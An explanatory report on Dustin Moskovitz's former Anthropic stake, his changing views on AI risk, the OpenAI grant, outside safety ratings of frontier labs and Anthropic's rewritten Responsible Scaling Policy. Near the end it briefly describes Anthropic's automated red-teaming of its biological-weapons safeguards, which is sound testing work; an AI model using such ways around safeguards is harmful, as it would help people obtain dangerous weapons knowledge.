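# Dustin Moskovitz's defense of Anthropic and the dispute over his stake

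## Moskovitz's ties to Anthropic and what is known of his stake

Dustin Moskovitz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook in 2004 and later the software company Asana. He is also the largest individual funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In 2021 he invested in Anthropic, then a new company and now one of the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For years afterwards he called Anthropic the most safety-focused of these labs. Critics answered that his stake made him a poor judge of the company, and their objection has grown stronger as the shares have risen in value. In November 2026, as Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record, Moskovitz said that it and its rivals should slow down.

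The names, offices and family ties behind this dispute are easy to establish, but the size of the stake is an estimate and the identity of its present owner is secret.

### The people and the organisations

Moskovitz gives his money away with his wife, Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by rich people to donate at least half their wealth, as Coacci recounts in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. Tuna has led the couple's philanthropy since 2011, and Moskovitz spent most of those years running Asana. He stepped down as its chief executive in 2025, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* he discussed philanthropy and AI safety as part of the reason.

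Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's private foundation. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, it had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024 and three unpaid directors: Tuna as president, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan.

Good Ventures relies on a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, to find and vet its grants. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in 2017, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In a post about the name change, its communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna chairs it, and according to Forbes it recommends almost all of the couple's grants. So its staff make the initial choice of grants, and the foundation's board, on which the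 couple hold two of three seats, makes the final decision.

Other donors have since joined. In its press release on the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described a move from one main philanthropic partner to several, and Forbes counted more than $200 million in commitments from fellow billionaires in 2025. But the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Critics who equate "Open Philanthropy money" with "Moskovitz money" are therefore nearly right about the source, though less right about who picks the grants.

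Anthropic makes the Claude models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, its chief executive and president, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees who thought the company was taking safety too lightly. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' profit. Many of its early staff and backers, like Moskovitz and Tuna, had links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and in which many people treat AI risk as a priority. Much of the closeness described below comes from that shared origin, because the few people who worried about AI in the 2010s funded, hired and in one case married each other.

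### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company that comes before her court has a conflict even if she would rule the same way without the shares, and even if she rules against the company. The usual remedy is for her to step aside, and nobody has to prove first that she is biased, which outsiders can seldom do. Non-financial interests, such as a relative's job or a wish to see an old decision vindicated, can also create a conflict.

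Other donors, grant applicants and journalists all have reason to care what the field's biggest funder thinks of Anthropic, so by this definition Moskovitz had a conflict of interest from the day he invested. Tuna has come close to conceding this, telling Forbes that one purpose of giving up the shares was to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". We can use a list of his ties to assess how strongly the conflict might have influenced his judgment, and in which direction, but not to establish whether it did.

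### The investment of 2021

Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A, a young company's first large round of investment, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, led the round. The EA Forum page on Anthropic lists Moskovitz among the other participants, with James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Moskovitz made this investment personally. By contrast, the $30 million that the couple's foundation gave to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 was a grant, which left them with no shares in OpenAI.

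Neither Moskovitz nor Anthropic has published how much he invested or what percentage he received. Estimates circulating online put his investment at $20 million to $50 million and his stake at 0.8 to 2.5 percent, but neither range has a primary source. The investment range is possible, given the size of the round and the fact that someone else led it. A 2.5 percent stake looks doubtful for 2025. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March of that year, which would have made the stake worth about $1.5 billion, three times Forbes's estimate. He may have owned 2.5 percent in 2021, before later investments diluted existing shareholders, but no public record confirms it.

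### Boardroom, family and staff

Moskovitz was also a board observer at Anthropic, which meant he could attend board meetings but not vote. He still held the role in October 2025 but had presumably given it up by November 2026, when the New York Times wrote that he "served" as an observer (*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, opening reposted by Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Neither he nor the company seems to have announced a date.

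The couple parted with their shares in early 2025. For at least six months afterward, Moskovitz had no personal money in the company but remained a board observer. That role is a reason both to trust and to doubt his account of Anthropic. An observer hears things that outside critics do not, and so may know better than they do how seriously the company takes safety. But he also spends hours with its leaders, hears their reasons directly, and normally owes them confidentiality, so outsiders can't check what he learned.

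The closest family tie is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and was for a time its co-chief executive. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and in early 2025 he went to work on safety at Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. He may still have a role at the organisation he co-founded. As of March 2026, the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* appears to list him as a board member, alongside Moskovitz, Tuna, Makan and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, though Wikipedia is weak evidence for this. If the entry is correct, an Anthropic employee married to Anthropic's president helps govern the body that advises Moskovitz on his giving.

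Another link was Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2023 was both a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy and a voting director of Anthropic. He has since left the board. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with a seventh seat vacant.

A newer tie is through Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds and his wife chairs. Semafor called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for a surge in giving from the AI companies' new wealth. Coefficient Giving therefore stands to gain from Anthropic's success even apart from Moskovitz's own shares, because the AI company's newly rich executives may donate to it too.

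Overall, the formal links have weakened since 2023. Muehlhauser has left the board, Moskovitz appears to have given up his observer seat, and the couple no longer own the shares. Karnofsky's move strengthened one of the personal links, and the others have not weakened.

### The transfer to a nonprofit

Forbes reported in November 2025 that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake, "worth an estimated $500 million", into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict. A year later Mike Levine, a spokesman for the couple, confirmed the early-2025 date to the Times and said the move was meant to ensure that neither of them would personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit.

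Some web pages mistakenly date the transfer to November 2025 because the news came out that month and Coacci's article in Fortune repeated the $500 million figure without saying when the transfer happened.

The couple most likely moved their whole Anthropic stake. Forbes and the Times both wrote of "their" stake without suggesting that the couple kept any of it. Levine's explanation would also make little sense if they had, because even a tenth of the shares would let them profit personally from the public offering. The evidence comes from press reports and a spokesman's word, and no public document yet confirms it.

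Two kinds of document might show whether Good Ventures received the shares. One is the foundation's annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which must list its investments. If Good Ventures received the shares, they should appear in its return for the year from July 2024 to June 2025. The returns on ProPublica's page stop at June 2024, some months too early. Kindora, a website that summarises the finances of grantmakers, draws on a newer return and gives a figure of $10.1 billion that looks like the foundation's total assets. Its summary is about grants and does not mention Anthropic, which proves little either way. Good Ventures took in $801 million in contributions in the year to June 2024 and $1.9 billion the year before, so another $500 million would not stand out in the totals.

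The recipient may also be another organization. Forbes noted that the couple give through both Good Ventures and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity to which a donor permanently transfers assets and then recommends how to grant them. The charity's public filings do not show which donor gave which asset, so if the shares went into such a fund, outsiders may never see them in a tax return.

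The other document is the S-1, the registration statement that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. According to Allocations, a firm that sells services to private investors, an S-1's table of major owners covers directors, officers and holders of more than 5 percent. An investor with about 1 percent and no vote on the board need not appear in it. The prospectus also identifies shareholders who sell in the offering, so the nonprofit would have had to be named only if it sold shares there.

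Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does show that a stake of this size carries little control. A company owned by the founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board. Whoever holds Moskovitz's old shares has well under 1 percent of the votes. Any influence he has had on the company came through the boardroom and his acquaintance with its leaders.

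### What the stake may be worth

Nobody has published a current value, so every figure in circulation is a calculation, and it starts from the $500 million in Forbes. The usual version assumes that this estimate rests on the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the company:

$500 million ÷ $61.5 billion ≈ 0.81 percent

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by mid-2026. If the holder still had 0.81 percent, the stake was worth about $7.8 billion. The Associated Press, in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026), valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At that value, the same share would be worth about $14 billion.

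These numbers are too high because they ignore dilution. Each time a company issues new shares, to investors or staff, the existing shares make up a smaller part of the company. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since March 2025. If the new shares issued since then make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged company, an older holding shrinks to (1 − *d*) times its former percentage. As a hypothetical example, if *d* were one fifth, a 0.81 percent stake would fall to 0.65 percent.

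A larger uncertainty is that Forbes did not say which valuation its estimate rests on. The shares moved in early 2025, but Forbes published the story in November, after Anthropic's September funding round had valued the company at $183 billion. If the $500 million reflects that later price, the stake was 0.27 percent of the company, and every later figure drops by two thirds.

| Anthropic's value | 0.81%, no dilution | 0.81%, then diluted by a fifth | 0.27%, no dilution |
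|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (mid-2026) | $7.8 billion | $6.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $1.75 trillion (first day of trading) | $14.2 billion | $11.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

These figures all assume that the nonprofit has sold none of its stake, which is also unknown. The Times wrote that the stake "would be worth billions of dollars today", which is consistent with every figure in the table. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

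A more exact number spread on X in September 2026. Kevin Bass, who posts there as kevinnbass (2026), wrote that the stock had gone from $500 million early in 2025 to "more than $7.7 billion" about sixteen months later. He was arguing that the organisations that evaluate AI models depend on this money. He called his work an audit and promised the evidence in a further post. His number seems to come from the multiplication above. Sixteen months from March 2025 is July 2026, when the $965 billion valuation was current, and 0.8 percent of $965 billion is $7.72 billion. The match doesn't prove where he got the number, but a figure taken from a filing would be unlikely to match so exactly a press estimate scaled up with no allowance for dilution.

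Bass also wrote that Good Ventures Foundation holds the stock and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The first claim may be true, but two months later the couple's spokesman was still declining to name the recipient. The second is doubtful even if the first is true. Forbes put the foundation's wealth at about $10 billion in November 2025. If that included the Anthropic shares at $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion has not changed, shares worth $7.7 billion would be about 45 percent of the total, and dilution would lower that percentage. At the first-day price, with no dilution, they would make up more than half.

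### What the transfer removes and what it leaves

The transfer was an irrevocable gift to a nonprofit, and Moskovitz and Tuna cannot use the proceeds for themselves when the nonprofit sells the shares. Aside from any tax deduction they received for the gift, they no longer gain or lose money from those shares. The charge that Moskovitz praised Anthropic to enrich himself therefore has no basis after early 2025, though it still has one for the four years before that.

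It is harder to say how much the gift changed, because Tuna and Moskovitz had long planned to give away the vast majority of their fortune and have said they want to do so as quickly as they can. If they meant it, most of the Anthropic money was already going to charity, and personal enrichment was probably never the stake's main appeal to Moskovitz. The transfer still counts for something because it made their intention legally binding, and not every signatory of the Giving Pledge has followed through.

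Even after the transfer to the nonprofit, the stake can still provide more money for causes Moskovitz chooses. Tuna said the return would go back into philanthropy. If the nonprofit is Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, the couple still direct or recommend its grants, and a higher share price still means more money for malaria nets and AI safety research. Moskovitz has organised his life around giving, and he may care about such a fund as much as other people care about their savings. At $14 billion, the stake would exceed the $11 billion personal fortune that Forbes attributed to him in 2025. It would also fund more than twenty years of the couple's giving at that year's rate of about $600 million.

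## What Moskovitz has said about Anthropic and other AI companies

Moskovitz was not worried about AI at first. He began investing in the field in 2012 through Vicarious, a research company whose board he also joined. At the time, he and Tuna were starting to give money alongside the EA community, where many people already feared that advanced AI could escape human control. He told Stratechery in October 2025 that he remembered thinking, "That's sci-fi." He had assumed that developers would build powerful systems on machines disconnected from the internet and shut them down if there was a problem.

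He now calls that reasoning "so dumb". He said that developers connect new systems to the internet immediately and that the most impressive demos have no security controls. He also brought up ChaosGPT, a program whose maker gave it the goal of destroying the world. Ten years earlier, he would have said that nobody would give an AI such a goal.

### From sceptic to short timelines

He was also wrong about language models. Around the time of GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought such models could not do maths and would never scale, meaning they would not keep improving as developers made them larger. He had set himself assumptions that events could falsify, and when he later went back over his predictions, he found that he had been "totally wrong".

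Moskovitz told this story about six years later, and some of the wording must be later too, because he recalled dismissing the models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that researchers coined in 2021. But an older comment supports the outline of his account. In about early 2023, he wrote on the EA Forum that he had moved towards shorter AI timelines (estimates of how soon AI will match or surpass people at most tasks) over the previous five years or so. He gave this as one reason why he and Tuna were spending too little on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The other was the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose foundation had funded the same kind of work.

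If Moskovitz has the date right, his concern began to grow in about 2018, roughly three years before he owned any Anthropic shares. The shares therefore can't have started it, but they could have shaped his view of which company to trust.

### The OpenAI grant and his defense of it

Moskovitz made his first large commitment to a frontier lab while he still doubted that language models would achieve much. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on building more capable models as well as on making them safe.

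Around March 2023, people on the EA Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with the board seat. Moskovitz replied that he wasn't sure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and pressing the other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee mentioning good results that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders therefore can't verify most of the seat's benefits.

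Moskovitz thought his critics were assuming that OpenAI might never have got going without the grant, so he reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky to work out what would have happened otherwise. He concluded that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, then gone to investors and set up its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019. The other likely possibility was that its other early donors, including Elon Musk, would have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%". If OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, the grant delayed the for-profit company, which fits his stated hope that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating". He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had added to acceleration.

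The 0 percent is correct, because OpenAI had announced itself in December 2015, more than a year before the grant. One commenter asked a harder question, whether OpenAI without the $30 million would have produced results good enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion before its money ran out. The commenter argued that frontier research is unpredictable and that a lab with money left after a failed experiment can try again, and compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough.

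On those invented numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The grant matters less if OpenAI could already afford many draws. If it could pay for *N* draws anyway, the grant raises the chance of a breakthrough by

0.99^*N* × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

With $100 million already available, the increase is about 9.5 percentage points. With $1 billion, it is about a thousandth of a point. The commenter accepted that the increase would be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million, so its size depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. Moskovitz pointed out that the original funders had promised "up to $1B", and he thought OpenAI could have drawn on it, but that promise did not guarantee the full amount. Another critic of the grant cited OpenAI's 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million, which was about a quarter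 of its expenses. That implies total spending of roughly $32 million, so $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of it.

Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had watched many funding rounds from the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research lab for most of its life, and said they took modest signs of progress and an investor who liked the story. He added that OpenAI would only have needed to replace $30 million, at any valuation, and could have done that with a much less impressive model than the one that won over Microsoft.

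This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI would have failed without the grant. It is weaker evidence that the grant didn't speed OpenAI up, because a lab that raises less money on worse terms will probably also move more slowly. Whether the grant sped OpenAI up or slowed it down depends on whether an earlier search for investors would have left OpenAI with more or less money by 2019, and neither side had evidence on that.

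Another objection was about people more than money. One commenter guessed that staff with EA motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI, and that donations had a tiny effect by comparison. The commenter did not think the grant was the reason most of those people worked there. Still, the worry applies at least as well to Anthropic, because it has its own links to EA.

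According to the New York Times story that Matrice Jacobine reposted, Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, and Anthropic "was supposed to be different".

### What Amodei told early backers

Moskovitz does not rank the leading labs on safety in his defense of the OpenAI grant, in the Stratechery interview or in his statement of November 2026. The view usually attributed to him, that Anthropic is the most safety-focused of those labs, is therefore best treated as a paraphrase. His most specific claim about Anthropic's caution is about a promise he believed the company had made.

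Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and said that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. This surprised many people in AI safety. They had understood that Anthropic would stay near the frontier to study powerful models, but would not advance the frontier and so push its rivals to go faster.

Moskovitz had also understood from Dario Amodei that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to commenters quoting him under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release. His original message has since been taken down, so the quote is second-hand.

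Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, then described his own talk with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models to the public, catching up only after another company released something better. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, also an early investor in Anthropic, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. That report is hearsay, and Singh does not seem to have confirmed it publicly.

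Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before he joined, he never got the idea that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. People there talked about thinking carefully about when to release models and about advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research, which he took as "general thoughts about strategy", not commitments. He said he had talked regularly with senior staff in those years and had never heard any of them make the promise. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had called the idea widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen the private quotation behind this claim, thought it had been misdescribed.

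These are all accounts of private conversations, and nobody has produced a recording or a written promise. Commenters who searched Amodei's public interviews found remarks that suggested restraint but did not promise it. They also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Some thought this showed that Amodei had told investors and safety advocates opposite things. Branwen disagreed, arguing that a company can be far ahead internally and still withhold its best model from the public.

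Amodei probably did describe some policy of holding back releases. Moskovitz and Branwen spoke to him separately, and both recall the unusual detail that the limit applied to what Anthropic launched, not to what it built. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if Branwen had written his account before he saw Moskovitz's. It is much harder to say whether Amodei meant the policy to bind the company. He may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, or made a promise and later changed his mind. Another commenter asked Anthropic directly and was told that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, but that answer reflects the company's position in 2024, not what Amodei said in 2022.

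One participant doubted that anyone had believed such a promise, since hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep it. Others answered that the promise had seemed more credible before ChatGPT, when companies had less money to gain from racing each other to build more capable AI. Moskovitz had expected more restraint than Anthropic was willing to guarantee, even though he had far better access to the company than most of its critics.

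### The interview of October 2025

Moskovitz recorded the Stratechery interview on 10 October 2025, when he was still a board observer but no longer a shareholder. He described himself as "pretty much a short timelines person", but added that he doesn't know what will happen and thinks advanced AI could arrive soon enough to justify acting now. While he ran Asana, he didn't have time to argue his side when he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers. He had also written in EA Forum comments that he wanted "agency over our grants".

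Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked Moskovitz whether running a company that needed to adopt AI aggressively conflicted with funding AI safety. Moskovitz said the conflict was only superficial. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen, followed by a backlash that would hurt both Asana and the AI labs, so he thought going more slowly would ultimately be faster.

He found his position at Anthropic harder to justify. A lab that creates capabilities may also create dangerous ones, and he thought this was true even of direct safety research such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. He compared it to dual-use research in biology, where the same findings can help cure a disease or spread one. He called this a "super real tension" and said he did not feel "super resolved" about it.

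That is a notable admission from someone who sits in the boardroom, and he did not follow it by defending the company's safety record. His praise for Anthropic in the interview was mostly for Claude Code, its programming tool, which he used heavily and admired because it tells users when it needs help. He also saw a possible danger in coding agents. He didn't think any lab had much of a technical lead that others couldn't copy, but he thought Anthropic might gain one if it kept its next generation of agents to itself and used them to build something.

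Thompson also suggested that the early alarm over GPT-2 now looked quaint. Moskovitz replied that researchers had feared that releasing GPT-2 would start a race, not that the model would take over. He blamed much of what followed on "Moloch", a name people in AI safety use for competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants.

But Moskovitz distanced himself from the people in EA who favoured a pause, describing them as a particular subgroup and saying "I'm not on that letter". He presumably meant the open letter of March 2023 that asked labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. He preferred narrower measures, and acknowledged Open Philanthropy's involvement in restrictions on chip exports, but complained that most of its other policy efforts had got nowhere. He answered the companies' warnings about a patchwork of regulations by asking,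 "Can we have one first?"

### The call to slow down

During 2026 Moskovitz became more openly critical. The Times reported that he had worried in several social media posts that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the paper published a statement in which he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

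Posts on X also claimed that Moskovitz had tried to get the share offering delayed. His statement doesn't support this, because he asked for slower AI development and didn't mention the timing of the sale. He had neither shares nor a board vote, so he had no obvious way to delay it. He could have made the request privately, but the claim remains a rumour without a document or a named witness to support it.

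Moskovitz had told Thompson thirteen months earlier that the industry should go "slower than we are", so the statement is less of a reversal than it may seem. But he had changed how he applied this view to Anthropic. After speaking in 2025 of an unresolved tension in his own role, he named the company in 2026 among those that should change course. He also contrasted the purpose of his investment with racing, which implied that Anthropic was now doing what he had hoped it would avoid.

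Moskovitz had been concerned about the risk since at least early 2023, and in 2025 he was already adding "if we survive" to a prediction about how the industry would develop. He did not say that OpenAI or Google was any safer than Anthropic. The statement is consistent with him thinking that Anthropic is the most careful of the companies and still wanting all of them to slow down. He also did not say how the slowdown should happen or whether he wanted Anthropic to go first. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it, while a joint slowdown would need an agreement or a law.

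## How outside assessments compare Anthropic with its rivals

Moskovitz's stake is a reason to give his opinion of Anthropic less weight, but it doesn't affect whether the opinion is true. Outside raters have compared the leading labs' published policies and tests, and critics, including a former employee, have described how Anthropic behaves.

### Three claims in one

The claim that Anthropic is the most safety-focused frontier lab strictly means only that it does better on safety than its rivals. It doesn't imply that Anthropic does well enough given the danger, or that the world is safer because the company exists, though many people take it to mean those things too.

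Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that a third lab then enters the field with a 1 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab causes a catastrophe rises from

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0 percent

to

1 − 0.98² × 0.99 ≈ 4.9 percent.

The newcomer is twice as safe as either rival, but the total risk has gone up, and 1 percent may be far too high. The newcomer could offset the increase by changing how the others behave. If its example led both rivals to cut their risk to 1.5 percent, the total would fall back to about 4 percent. If the extra competition made them hurry and raised their risk to 2.5 percent, the total would be about 5.9 percent. So the third claim depends largely on Anthropic's effect on other companies, which a grade for its own practices doesn't measure.

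### The grades

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies in the domains they knew, against absolute standards and with no fixed weights. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

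| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Anthropic was best in every domain of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. In a later assessment, it came first overall and in five of the six domains. OpenAI led on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, because it ran a broader set of tests and used more outside testers.

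Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is widest in governance, where the experts assessed company structure and whistleblower protection. It almost disappears in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The experts found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for this danger, the one Moskovitz worries about most, and one expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The index therefore supports the first claim and contradicts the second.

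A narrower rating puts Anthropic barely ahead of OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored only the companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risk. Its 65 weighted criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, and the median of twelve companies was 18 percent. Anthropic was ahead on governance and planned safeguards, and OpenAI on identifying risks and setting measurable limits for them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so Anthropic could have gained 17 points by borrowing from its competitors.

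The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. They differ in the lower rankings, where SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind and the institute put it well below.

Both raters have ties of their own. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose largest donor has been Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Tallinn's investment might be expected to help Anthropic's grade, but the institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. The institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). SaferAI discloses that it helped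 write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third in its rating with 24 percent.

A bigger weakness is that the raters depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft or how seriously staff take safety. Stelling and colleagues scored commitments at face value, although companies sometimes break them. They cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. These ratings are good evidence about policies and published tests, but much weaker evidence about what a company will do when a safeguard threatens its revenue or competitive position.

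### The promise to pause

The SaferAI score applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the score doesn't cover the current policy.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. The 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite.

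Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes two conditional promises to delay its most capable models:

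- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

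Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the October 2024 version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Moskovitz's belief that Amodei had promised to hold back at the frontier may have been a similar misunderstanding.

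Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. But Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic largely grades its own work. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system that matched or beat hundreds of outside testers at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The work is useful, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

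The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel were harsher. One wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse it. Anthropic's overall grade still stayed at C+ after the change.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because keeping it might have meant falling behind. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so no pause was due and it did not break the promise. That difference is small for anyone who valued the promise as protection against competitive pressure.

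### Earlier commitments and lobbying

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, had accused Anthropic of walking back commitments before the 2026 rewrite. He said the company had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next danger level before it reached the current one, and had narrowed its protection against theft by insiders. The policy's changelog confirms both changes, dates them to March and May 2025, and gives reasons for them. It doesn't settle his further charge that Anthropic was not open about them at the time.

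He also objected to agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Anthropic has since promised not to use such agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns.

Samin's charge about lobbying is more serious, because it weakens Anthropic's defense of the rewrite. He argued that the company tried to weaken or block strong rules in the European Union, California (SB 1047) and New York (the RAISE Act). By his account, it opposed mandatory safety plans, an independent regulator and enforcement before any harm occurs. If Anthropic cannot pause alone because its rivals would overtake it, a law that binds everyone is the obvious remedy. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

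Part of the record favours Anthropic. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. In its index, the Future of Life Institute also advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to align their positions on legislation with their safety commitments. Anthropic may well have lobbied for weaker rules than its principles call for and still have a better record on legislation than its main rivals.

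### Coxon's resignation and the critics of November 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a story for Fortune, that Coxon warned the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI without human help.

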